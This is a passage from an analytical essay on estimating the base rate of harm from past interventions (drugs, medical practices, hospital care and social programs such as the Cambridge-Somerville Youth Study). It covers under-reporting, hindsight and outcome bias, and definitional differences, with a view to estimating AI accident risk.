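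An adverse event is any bad outcome during or after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it, so Golder and colleagues' figures do not show that the published literature understates the danger of treatments by 64 percent. Suppose 40 patients in a treatment group and 20 in an equally large control group have heart trouble, and an article leaves out 64 percent of the cases in each group. It then reports about 14 and 7 cases. The treatment still appears to double the risk, although the evidence is weaker and the number of extra cases looks much smaller.

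In the review by Golder and colleagues, adding unpublished data to the pooled results of several trials made the risk estimate more precise in 15 of 20 analyses. In most cases, it did not markedly change the direction of the risk or its statistical significance, though three increases in risk became statistically significant and one no longer was. Golder and colleagues warn that these examples are too few to be reassuring. They also note that researchers may be more likely to publish a comparison when it shows a large gap between published and unpublished data, which would make the typical gap look bigger than it is.

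### Why missing reports need not mean missed drugs

A regulator can identify a harmful drug even if doctors fail to report 94 percent of reactions to it, because a widely used drug can produce many reactions and the regulator needs only enough reports to become suspicious. The share of harmful drugs that regulators miss can therefore be lower than the share of reactions that doctors fail to report. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a regulator investigates after five reports and each reaction has the same independent chance of being reported. The two reporting rates, 6 and 15 percent, match Hazell and Shakir's medians of 94 and 85 percent under-reporting.

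| Reactions that occur | Chance of at least five reports if doctors report 6% | Chance if doctors report 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | under 1% | 17% |
| 50 | 18% | 89% |
| 100 | 72% | over 99% |
| 200 | 99% | over 99% |

A regulator could identify nearly all the drugs that cause hundreds of adverse reactions even if it missed nearly all the reactions. It is more likely to miss a drug if few people take it or the reaction is rare.

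The calculation doesn't work for a harm like infertility from DES. Doctors did not suspect the drug, so the chance that they would report a case as a drug reaction was close to zero, and more cases would hardly have increased the number of reports. Hazell and Shakir's figures can't include such harms, since they cover only reactions that somebody had found. Their review leaves open how much under-reporting affects public health decisions.

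### The share of harmful interventions that people recognize

For estimating a base rate, what matters is the share of harmful interventions that anyone ever recognizes as harmful. Call this share *d*. If people never mistake a harmless intervention for a harmful one, then:

observed rate = *d* × true rate

Suppose 1.35 percent of a group of interventions have a recognized serious harm. If people recognize half of the harmful ones, *d* is 0.5 and the true rate is 1.35/0.5, or 2.7 percent. Hazell and Shakir's 6 percent applies to reactions rather than drugs, so using it as *d* would wrongly give 22.5 percent.

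Accounting for false accusations would lower the estimate. If people also wrongly blamed 0.5 percent of the harmless interventions, the true rate in this example would be about 1.7 percent rather than 2.7 percent. The value of *d* also changes with time. For a group of drugs whose harms all took 20 years to appear, *d* would be zero for most of that period, however carefully regulators kept their records.

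Nobody has a good general estimate of *d*, because measuring it would require knowing about the harms that everyone missed. Research on innovation offers at most a clue. In *Unintended and Undesirable Consequences of Innovation*, Sveiby, Gripenberg and colleagues searched a large database for articles with "innovation" in the title that studied undesirable consequences. They found only 26, about 1 in 1,000, and report that this share had not changed since the 1960s. When they surveyed authors about the reasons, the main answers were researchers' bias in favor of innovation and the vested interests of funding agencies.

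The 1 in 1,000 figure counts articles rather than harmful innovations, so it is not an estimate of *d*. One article can be enough to expose a harm. The title search also leaves out most medical and environmental research, such as Herbst's studies of DES, which don't have "innovation" in their titles. Sveiby and colleagues found that other fields discuss undesirable consequences under different names.

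The figure is better evidence that people who study innovation itself seldom look for harm. *Challenging the Innovation Paradigm* (Gripenberg, Sveiby and Segercrantz, 2012) cites a 1983 review in which 0.2 percent of articles addressed consequences, apparently of any kind. *Negative consequences* (Segercrantz and Sveiby, 2025) says that research on innovation within organizations has long neglected innovation's negative consequences, although a critical field is emerging.

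### When missed harms outweigh famous disasters

Missed harms lower the estimate and famous disasters raise it, and which effect is larger depends on how the analyst collected the cases. For the earlier list of 40 famous interventions, correcting for fame cut the rate of serious harm from 75 percent to about 23 percent or about 3 percent, depending on the size of the correction. The corrected rates count only recognized harms, so the analyst still has to divide them by *d*.

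Bringing the 23 percent back up to 75 percent would require *d* to be about 0.31, meaning people had missed more than two-thirds of all harmful interventions. Starting from 3 percent, they would have to have missed about 96 percent. Missing so many is possible for subtle harms but hard to believe for disasters on the scale of thalidomide. A list of famous cases therefore probably still overstates the rate of serious harm, even after allowing for cases nobody noticed.

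The balance is different for a complete cohort, a group that researchers define before they know the outcomes and then follow in full. One example is all the drugs that a regulator approved in a given decade. Fame can't inflate the rate, because the denominator includes obscure drugs as well as notorious ones. If regulators recognize only half of the harmful drugs, the observed rate is half the true rate, unless harmless drugs wrongly classed as harmful offset the ones they missed.

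## Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging past accidents

Even with a complete cohort, calculating a rate of harm requires someone to judge in each case whether the intervention caused the harm and whether its makers should have foreseen it. That person usually knows how the case ended, which can bias both judgments. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

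Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, used an example that separates hindsight bias from outcome bias. A 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate, and the man recovers in one version and dies in the other. A reader of the second version who thinks the doctor should have expected the death, or that the risk must have been higher than 8 percent, shows hindsight bias. A reader who accepts the 8 percent but thinks less of the decision because the man died shows outcome bias. On a simple calculation, such patients would live to about 69 on average with the operation (0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 55) and to 65 without it, so the decision was defensible in both versions.

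### How likely an outcome seems afterwards

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003, reported the classic experiments on hindsight bias. He gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, each with four possible outcomes. Some students read only the description, while others also read that one of the outcomes, often a false one, had really happened. All of them then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

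Students who did not know how the war ended gave the British a 34 percent chance of victory on average, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57 percent. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with 80 to 100 students in each. Telling students an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and roughly doubled its estimated odds.

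Asking people to disregard the outcome made little difference. Another 80 students tried to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. When 94 others guessed what uninformed students had answered, the gap was 8.7 points. Fischhoff also found that reporting an outcome multiplied its estimated odds more when the outcome had seemed less likely. Hindsight might therefore distort judgments of rare accidents more than average. This is an extrapolation, however, because the least likely outcome in the experiment had an estimated chance of about 6 percent, far higher than that of most accidents.

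Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, reports an effect size of 0.60, meaning that the average answers of the two groups differed by 0.60 times the typical spread of answers within a group. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tried the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect size of 0.12. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its description is so similar to that of the Brazilian study that both may come from one project.

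Two meta-analyses suggest that hindsight bias is probably real. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect size of 0.39, with a confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. If people's answers follow a bell curve, about 65 percent of those who know the outcome give a higher estimate than the average person who doesn't. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and reports a correlation of 0.17, which converts to an effect size of about 0.35. Both analyses found especially large effects for general-knowledge questions. The 2004 analysis found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are more relevant to accident records.

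### How good a decision seems afterwards

Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). A doctor's decision to operate scored 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70. Baron and Hershey also asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed outcome bias in their ratings.

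Twenty students is a tiny sample, and each saw both versions of every case. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a death. The effect size was 1.10 when the doctor made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did, both much larger than the average for hindsight bias. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but the 44 who said it should not still gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death.

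Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. If all we know about a space program is that a shuttle exploded, poor decisions are a reasonable first guess. It is a mistake to keep counting the explosion against the decision after learning everything the decision-makers knew. Anyone reading a short account of an old accident is between these two situations, because the account gives only part of what the decision-makers knew.

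Experts also judge by outcomes. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which anesthesia had injured a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, whether the care had been appropriate. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury became permanent and rose by 28 points when a permanent one became temporary. The pattern was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Every case involved an injury, so a difference in severity alone was enough to change the ratings. This is a problem for anyone working from well-known accidents, which tend to be severe.

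Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked participants whether a city should take precautions to protect a riverside property owner from floods. One group saw the evidence as an administrative hearing held before any flood, and another saw parallel evidence as a trial held after one. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that 24 percent of the first group thought the city should hire bridge tenders for the coming winter, while 56.9 percent of those who knew about the flood thought it should have done so. A third group watched the same trial with a warning from the judge, which Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) describes as a caution about predicting an event one knows has happened. The figure for this group was also 56.9 percent.

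Both biases may have contributed to this result. Participants who knew about the flood rated it as more likely, which is hindsight bias, and they may also have blamed the city simply because the flood caused damage, which would be outcome bias.

### From biased judgments to a biased rate

The estimated rate of harm depends most directly on which harms reviewers attribute to an intervention. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new products are followed by an unusual number of injuries, and proper comparisons would trace the injuries to the product in 20 of those cases, a rate of 2 percent. If reviewers who know about the injuries find the connection obvious in 30 cases, they will estimate a rate of 3 percent.

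Fischhoff suggests that this may happen because people fit the outcome together with everything else they know, which makes the details leading up to it seem important. Students who had read that the British won rated the relevance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8 out of 7, while students who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, a reviewer who knows how a product launch turned out could easily see an unremarkable detail of it as important.

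There is less direct evidence that people are especially prone to attributing harms to decisions. Aiyer and colleagues expected people to hold decision-makers more responsible for failures but found the opposite, with average ratings of 5.5 out of 7 after a failure and 6.0 after a success. People may overestimate the effect of decisions generally, whether the outcome is good or bad. In a record mainly of disasters, that would still lead them to attribute too many harms to decisions.

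Judgments of preventability leave the past rate *r* unchanged, but they affect what people conclude from it about AI. If a share *p* of past harms was preventable, and AI developers manage to avoid all of that kind, then:

rate for AI = *r* × (1 − *p*)

If *r* is 4 percent, the estimate for AI is 3 percent when *p*, the preventable share of past harms, is a quarter, and 1 percent when it is three-quarters. Reviewers who overestimate *p* therefore make AI look safer than the record justifies.

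Warnings are harder to express in a formula, and they look clearer after a harm than they did before it. *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff's introduction to his early work, describes how people blamed the American naval commander at Pearl Harbor for missing signals that had been buried in noise before the attack. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (2016) gives a later example. In 2012, an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in jail for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed about 300 people. An appeals court acquitted the scientists two years later.

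A warning sign that predicts accidents can still be wrong most of the time. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 projects, 20 ended in a serious accident. Staff raised written concerns in 18 of those 20 and in 294 of the other 980. Someone who studies only the accidents finds that managers ignored a warning in 90 percent of them. But managers received warnings on 312 projects, and fewer than 6 percent of those projects had a serious accident.

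### How far a count of preventable deaths can move

Estimates of preventable hospital deaths depend heavily on the exact question that reviewers answer. The US Institute of Medicine's 1999 report on medical error estimated that preventable hospital errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 Americans a year. *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, a review of the evidence behind that report, found that the original studies had not defined "preventable" and that nobody had formally assessed how reliable the reviewers' judgments were. It called the methods behind the upper figure highly subjective.

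Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested such judgments in a 2001 study of 111 deaths at seven hospitals for American veterans. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* reports that doctors reviewing the records thought optimal care could have prevented 22.7 percent of the deaths, but rated only 6 percent as "probably or definitely" preventable. After accounting for how ill the patients had been and how much the reviewers disagreed, Hayward and Hofer estimated that 0.5 percent of the patients would have lived another three months or more in good cognitive health with optimal care. KFF Health News gives the corresponding national figure as 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year.

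The smallest number is not necessarily the right one, since a patient who would have lived two more months still died early because of an error. The study also doesn't measure hindsight bias, because all the reviewers knew that the patients had died, so there was no uninformed group for comparison. Some reviewers may have had the opposite bias. A critic writing in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (2001) suggested that doctors who disliked the Institute of Medicine's figures may have wanted to show that things were not so bad. But the critic also noted that the 6 percent was close to the 8 percent in an earlier study whose reviewers had no such motive. Changing the question reviewers answer can apparently change counts of preventable harm more than fortyfold, even though the counts can be fairly stable when the question stays the same.

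### Careless designers or inevitable harm

Hindsight can raise or lower an estimate of AI accident risk. If past designers look careless, people naturally expect careful AI developers to do better, so they lower their estimate. They raise it if the past harm looks inevitable, because developers then seem able to do little to prevent accidents.

The experiments give more support to the idea that hindsight makes people look careless than to the idea that it makes outcomes look inevitable. Most of Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors condemned a decision that three-quarters of the uninformed group had thought reasonable. Only 2.1 percent of Fischhoff's informed students said that the reported outcome had been certain, so knowing what happened made it look more likely but rarely inevitable. This suggests that hindsight more often produces false reassurance about AI than false alarm. But none of these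 experiments asked people to predict the safety of a new technology, and someone who has just read a book about disasters may well react differently from a student who has read 150 words about a war.

Outcome bias also makes bad decisions look good when they happen to turn out well. A company that releases a product without proper tests and harms nobody will look competent afterwards. An analyst who judges safety practices by their results will therefore count some dangerous practices as sound, and will underestimate the risk when AI developers adopt them.

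### What reduces the bias

Telling people about hindsight bias does not seem to reduce it. The judge's warning had no effect on the share of jurors who thought the city should have acted, and Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not obtain smaller effects. Outcome bias may be easier to reduce. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which drawing people's attention to the decision-makers' intentions before they judged the decision weakened the bias.

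Hiding the outcome is more reliable. A reviewer can read the file up to the day of the decision and judge whether the decision was reasonable. The files must include harmless cases too, or reviewers will infer that every case ended in harm. The method fails for famous accidents, since anyone who reads about a new German sedative of 1957 will recognize thalidomide. It also can't settle whether an intervention caused a harm, because a reviewer has to know about the harm to answer that. A control group is a better remedy for that problem. Where hiding the outcome is impractical, researchers can use twin cases like those of Caplan and colleagues to measure how much knowing the outcome sways a particular set of reviewers.

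People also misremember what they expected, a problem that forecasts written beforehand solve. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. As Fischhoff reports, the students later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't. Many events occurred that the students had rated very unlikely in their written forecasts, but they remembered giving almost none of these events such a low rating. Few makers of past drugs or chemicals left such forecasts. AI developers could record before each release how often they expect serious accidents, so that later analysts don't have to rely on memory.

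### Whether a modest bias matters

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham call the overall effect of hindsight bias small and think it may be less worrying than the literature assumes. They estimate that it might change no one's decisions in some conditions and those of at most 7 to 27 percent of people in others. Part of the change in people's judgments may also be real learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study in which people who learned some correct answers showed hindsight bias but also made better estimates for new questions on the same subject.

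This objection holds for estimates that come from lists of famous disasters. If knowing the outcome doubles the odds that a reviewer blames the intervention, a true share of 10 percent becomes 18 percent, and 30 percent becomes 46 percent. Doubling the odds can never more than double the share. Correcting for fame can cut the odds of harm by a factor of ten or a hundred, so hindsight is a minor error in comparison.

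Bias from knowing the outcome is harder to dismiss in a complete cohort, where cases are not selected for their fame. An error of up to a factor of two is about as large there as the error from overlooking half of the harmful interventions, and it works in the opposite direction. Averages across all studies may also understate the problem for accident reviews, because the anesthesiologists changed about 30 percent of their verdicts and outcome bias in the large replication was two to three times the average size of hindsight bias.

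## Rates of harm in medicine

Medicine offers some of the best complete cohorts, because researchers can take every drug a regulator approved in a given period and count how many proved harmful. They have also measured harm from medical practices and hospital care, where the denominator is harder to define.

### New drugs after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 222 new drugs from 2001 through 2010. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all of them until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. In their results, which katheride reproduces in *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, the rate of harm depends heavily on how harm is defined. Three drugs (1.35 percent) left the market because of safety concerns, but 71 (32 percent) had at least one "postmarket safety event", meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent label warning)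 or a public safety communication. Half of these 71 drugs had their first event within 4.2 years of approval.

The withdrawal rate is imprecise because it comes from only three drugs. A 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.9 percent.

*How safe are new drugs* (Lexchin, 2014) covers the 528 new drugs that Canada approved from 1990 through 2009. By October 2013, 22 of the 528 (4.2 percent) had left the market. Of these, 19 (3.6 percent of all approvals) left for safety reasons, two because their risks outweighed their benefits without a specific safety problem, and one because of concerns about how its trials were run. Follow-up ranged from 3 to 23 years. The median withdrawal came about three and a half years after approval, but Canada took more than 21 years to withdraw synthetic salmon calcitonin, a hormone drug linked to cancer.

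Lexchin also cites withdrawal rates of 2.9 percent for drugs approved in the United States from 1975 to 1999 and 5.5 percent for drugs approved in the European Union from 1999 to 2009. He suggests that differences in the mix of drugs and in regulators' willingness to act may explain some of the variation. Chance could also explain some of it, including the gap between Downing's 1.35 percent and Canada's 3.6 percent.

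The FDA sometimes grants "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious illnesses based on indirect measures, such as whether a tumor shrinks, before trials show that patients live longer or feel better. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, examined all 52 new cancer drugs that received such approval from 2011 through 2020, following each for at least four years. The FDA took some safety action on 36 of them (69 percent), and two (3.8 percent) left the market for safety reasons.

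The 69 percent is much higher than Downing's 32 percent because most of the actions it includes were additions to the "warnings and precautions" section of a drug's label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Mooghali and colleagues found six drugs with new boxed warnings, four with safety communications and two withdrawals. So at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23 percent, had an event that Downing and colleagues would have counted. Fricker, writing for the cancer news site ecancer, reports a similar rate, 21.4 percent, for the cancer and blood-disease drugs in Downing's cohort.

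### Treatments, practices and hospital stays

In *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022) looked at treatments of every kind, including drugs, surgery, exercise and psychological therapy. They took a random sample of reviews by Cochrane, an organization that combines the results of medical trials, and found 1,567 interventions that met their criteria and had been compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care. The reviews showed a statistically significant harm for 127 of them, or 8.1 percent.

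However, the reviews had measured harms for only 577 of the interventions. Among these, the rate of significant harm was 22 percent. If none of the other 990 interventions were harmful, the overall rate would be 8.1 percent, and if they all were, it would be 71 percent. The true rate is probably closer to 8.1 percent, since researchers have more reason to measure harms when they expect to find some.

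Unmeasured harms also distort comparisons between treatments. Howick and colleagues found that reviews had measured harms for 431 of 820 drug treatments but only 28 of 247 behavioral and psychological ones. They found significant harm from 107 of the drugs and 3 of the behavioral and psychological treatments. Drugs therefore look about eleven times as likely to do harm as the other treatments when the rates include every treatment, but a little over twice as likely when they include only treatments with measured harms, though 28 treatments is a small sample.

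Howick and colleagues defined harm broadly. They recorded the first harm each review reported, whatever its severity, and only 2 of the 127 significant harms were increases in deaths. High-quality evidence supported only 18 of the 127. Follow-up time varied from trial to trial, so the 8.1 percent figure does not apply to any single time period.

In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) reviewed ten years of original articles in a leading medical journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of these (40 percent), the practice was no better than a lesser therapy, a result they call a "reversal". Another 138 articles (38 percent) confirmed that the practice was better, and the rest were inconclusive. Follow-up varied by study.

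Based on this result, the health care research firm Advisory Board (2013) reported that about 40 percent of current medical practices may be ineffective. But the 363 articles are not a random sample of medical practice. Researchers are more likely to test a practice they doubt, and journals may prefer results that overturn common beliefs. The correction used for famous disasters also applies here. If ineffective practices were six times as likely as effective ones to appear in such an article, the 40 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 10 percent.

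In 2019, Prasad and others extended the search to 3,017 randomized trials in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They found 396 reversals and reported this as 13 percent of all the trials. But 1,373 of the trials tested new practices, which could not count as reversals. Excluding them raises the rate to 24 percent of the trials of established practices. This is still well below 40 percent, perhaps partly because the 2019 study covered different journals and years and excluded reversals that systematic reviews had refuted.

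Harm to hospital patients is easier to sample fairly. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023), by David Bates and colleagues, reports on a random sample of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Nurses searched the medical records for possible adverse events, and doctors then confirmed them. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the study defined an adverse event as an unintended physical injury from medical care that led to death or required extra monitoring, treatment or hospitalization. Adverse events occurred in 23.6 percent of admissions, preventable events in 6.8 percent, and preventable events that were at least serious in 1 percent. Seven patients died from adverse events, and the doctors judged one of the deaths preventable.

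Hindsight bias may have affected the judgments of preventability, and the count of all adverse events depends on how they are defined. A 1991 Harvard study found adverse events in 3.7 percent of admissions, compared with 23.6 percent in the later study, and Fierce Healthcare attributes the difference to the Harvard study's narrower criteria. The increase therefore doesn't show that hospitals became six times as dangerous.

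### Harmful, useless, and harmful but worth it

These studies mix three kinds of bad result. In one, a treatment leaves patients worse off than no treatment would. Howick and colleagues give the example of drugs for irregular heartbeat, which doctors prescribed widely to prevent deaths after heart attacks until a placebo-controlled trial found that they increased deaths.

Other treatments don't work. In 2008, the FDA gave accelerated approval to bevacizumab (Avastin) for breast cancer that had spread. Later research found that it did not help these patients live longer, and the FDA withdrew its approval for that use in 2011. Most of the evidence Prasad and colleagues counted likewise shows a lack of benefit, so their 40 percent is not a rate of injury, though a practice that is no better than a lesser therapy may still do net harm if it has worse side effects.

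A treatment can also injure some patients and still be worth using. Fan, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, followed 214 drugs for rare diseases that the FDA approved from 1999 through 2018. Over a median follow-up of 6.7 years, 69 percent had a safety-related change to their label, and 14.5 percent had a severe safety event, usually a stronger version of an existing boxed warning. None left the market permanently. Sales of the leukemia drug ponatinib stopped in 2013 because it could cause life-threatening blood clots. Sales resumed two months later for a narrower group of patients, because the benefits to them seemed to outweigh the risk.

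Regulators weigh a drug's harms against its benefits when deciding whether to withdraw it, so withdrawal rates understate how often drugs injure people, especially when patients have few alternatives. A count of AI accidents, by contrast, includes harms regardless of how useful the system is. The closest medical equivalent would be a count of drugs that seriously injured patients, whether or not they stayed on sale. Downing's 32 percent is closer to that than his 1.35 percent, but it is still imperfect because the FDA may issue a warning about a risk that has injured few people or none.

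### Why the rates differ so much

The table compares the main results. "Severe" and "serious" follow each study's own definition.

| Study | Denominator | What counts as harm | Follow-up | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | 222 new US drugs | Withdrawal for safety | Median 11.7 years | 1.35% |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 new US drugs | Withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication | Median 11.7 years | 32% |
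| Lexchin | 528 new Canadian drugs | Withdrawal for safety | 3 to 23 years | 3.6% |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval | Withdrawal for safety | At least 4 years | 3.8% |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval | Any safety action | At least 4 years | 69% |
| Fan and colleagues | 214 drugs for rare diseases | Severe safety event | Median 6.7 years | 14.5% |
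| Howick and colleagues | 1,567 interventions in Cochrane reviews | Statistically significant harm | Varies by trial | 8.1% |
| Prasad and colleagues | 363 tests of established practices | No better than a lesser therapy | Varies by study | 40% |
| *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* | 2,809 hospital admissions | Any adverse event | Record of the admission | 23.6% |
| *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* | 2,809 hospital admissions | Preventable and serious adverse event | Record of the admission | 1% |

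The highest rate in the table is about 70 times the lowest. Much of this variation comes from differences in how harm is defined. For example, two rows cover the same 222 drugs over the same period, but one rate is 24 times the other.

An even broader definition can make nearly every drug look harmful. In *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026) traced treatments for acute injuries from animal studies to the market. They found "major safety concerns" with 86 percent of the successful treatments, of which there were only about seven. A new boxed warning counted as a major concern, as did lawsuits by more than 1,000 patients. Counting lawsuits also lets publicity affect the rate, and using a complete cohort is supposed to prevent that.

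The rate of harm also depends on the unit counted. Downing and colleagues counted drugs, while Bates and colleagues counted admissions, and a patient may have many treatments during one hospital stay. If a patient had 20 treatments, each with a 1.3 percent chance of causing an injury, the chance of at least one injury would be about 23 percent. A rate per drug also doesn't account for how many people took each drug. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that increased the risk of heart problems, was Canada's tenth most prescribed drug the year before its withdrawal. In Lexchin's count it has the same weight as troglitazone, a diabetes drug that never went on sale in Canada.

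Researchers also find more harm when they monitor drugs more closely. Of 13 cancer drugs whose accelerated approvals required follow-up safety analyses, 12 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of 39 other drugs. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active monitoring may make harms easier to detect. The FDA may also have required these analyses for drugs it was already worried about, so the drugs themselves could explain part of the difference.

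Some of the variation reflects real differences in danger or in how people use the products. Fricker reports safety events for 60 percent of the psychiatric drugs in Downing's cohort, nearly three times the rate for cancer and blood-disease drugs. Anyone who compares AI with drugs therefore still has to choose which kind of drug to use for the comparison.

### What testing before sale does to the rate

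All the drug rates are for products that had already passed clinical trials. According to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, the FDA has traditionally required companies to show that a drug is safe and effective before approval, generally with at least two well-controlled trials. Entwistle and colleagues cite estimates that only 5 to 10 percent of drugs that enter human trials are approved. The rates exclude the drugs that failed, so they can't be used to estimate how dangerous those drugs would have been.

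Estimating the rate of harm among all the candidates requires a correction like the earlier one for fame:

odds of harm before screening = odds of harm after screening × *g*/*f*

Here *g* is the chance that a harmless candidate passes, and *f* is the chance that a harmful one does. Lexchin's 3.6 percent corresponds to odds of about 0.037. If harmless drugs are twice as likely as harmful ones to pass, about 7 percent of the candidates were harmful, and if they are ten times as likely, about 27 percent were.

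The share of drugs that fail doesn't determine *g*/*f*, because companies abandon many drugs for being ineffective. Entwistle and colleagues found that 15 of the 83 drugs they classified had definitively failed in trials, but they defined failure in terms of efficacy. If screening removed drugs only for being ineffective, the rate of harm could be the same before and after.

Clinical trials also miss some harms. The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in 1 in 10,000 people, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about a 90 percent chance of including no such reaction. Harms that appear after long delays, such as those of DES, are even harder to catch.

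Comparing drugs that went through different kinds of review gives some evidence about the effects of weaker screening. In Downing's cohort, drugs with accelerated approval had safety events at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs, after adjusting for other factors. Drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline had 1.9 times the rate. But drugs with reviews of less than 200 days had less than half the rate, perhaps because the evidence for them was unusually clear. These comparisons can't show what would happen without screening, because even drugs with accelerated approval go through human trials.

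A steady withdrawal rate doesn't show that screening before approval has stayed equally strict. In Canada, the rate stayed between 3.9 and 4.4 percent in each five-year period that Lexchin studied, while reports of adverse reactions rose much faster than prescriptions. Lexchin suggests that monitoring may have improved while screening became weaker. But if monitoring had improved, regulators should have recognized a larger share of the harmful drugs, so a constant withdrawal rate would suggest that fewer were reaching the market, unless regulators had also become more reluctant to withdraw them.

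Regulators don't screen most AI products this way, apart from some medical devices, so the rate of harm among approved drugs will understate the risk of an AI product that otherwise resembles a drug. AI developers test their own products, so the right comparison is somewhere between an approved drug and one that nobody has tested. Where it falls depends on how many dangerous products the developers' tests catch and whether developers hold those products back.

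Other differences between drugs and AI could outweigh this bias. Researchers choose drug candidates for their effects on the body, so an untested drug may well be more dangerous than a typical untested AI product. An AI company can also fix some faults with a software update, while a drug company usually can't change the molecule it sells. So although the drug rates are too low as estimates for drugs that skip testing, they are not necessarily too low for AI.

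## Rates of harm in social programs

Social programs such as counseling, boot camps and school lessons don't usually need a regulator's approval before they start, so their rates of harm avoid one problem with the drug rates. But many organizers never compare their participants with a control group, which makes harm harder to detect. Many participants in the best-known harmful program thought it was a success.

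### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and Harvard professor, founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in 1935 to test whether a steady adult friend could keep boys out of crime. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes the study's design. Staff recruited boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class parts of two Massachusetts cities, choosing similar numbers of "difficult" and "average" boys so that taking part would not mark anyone as a delinquent. Psychologists rated 650 boys on 142 characteristics and sorted them into 325 similar pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got help, except for 48 boys, most of them brothers whom staff kept in the same group. Wartime shortages reduced the study to 253 pairs in 1942.

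*Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) reports that social workers visited each boy in the program about twice a month for five and a half years on average. More than half of the boys were tutored, over 100 received medical or psychiatric attention, and almost half went to summer camp. The control group got no organized help.

The first two follow-ups found no significant effect on crime. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 1948, 96 of the original 325 treated boys had appeared in court, compared with 92 of the 325 controls. By 1956, 107 of the 253 remaining treated boys had a conviction for a serious crime, compared with 95 of the 253 controls.

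Joan McCord, a criminologist who had worked on the 1956 follow-up, then traced the men in middle age. In *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects* (McCord, 1978), 182 treated men and 183 control men had criminal records, but 78 percent of the treated offenders had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67 percent of the control offenders. The treated men were also more likely to have symptoms of alcoholism, signs of mental illness, and stress-related disease, and more likely to have died before 35. In McCord's 1981 analysis, 42 percent of the treated men and 32 percent of the controls had at least one undesirable outcome, which she defined as a serious conviction, a death before 35, or a diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression.

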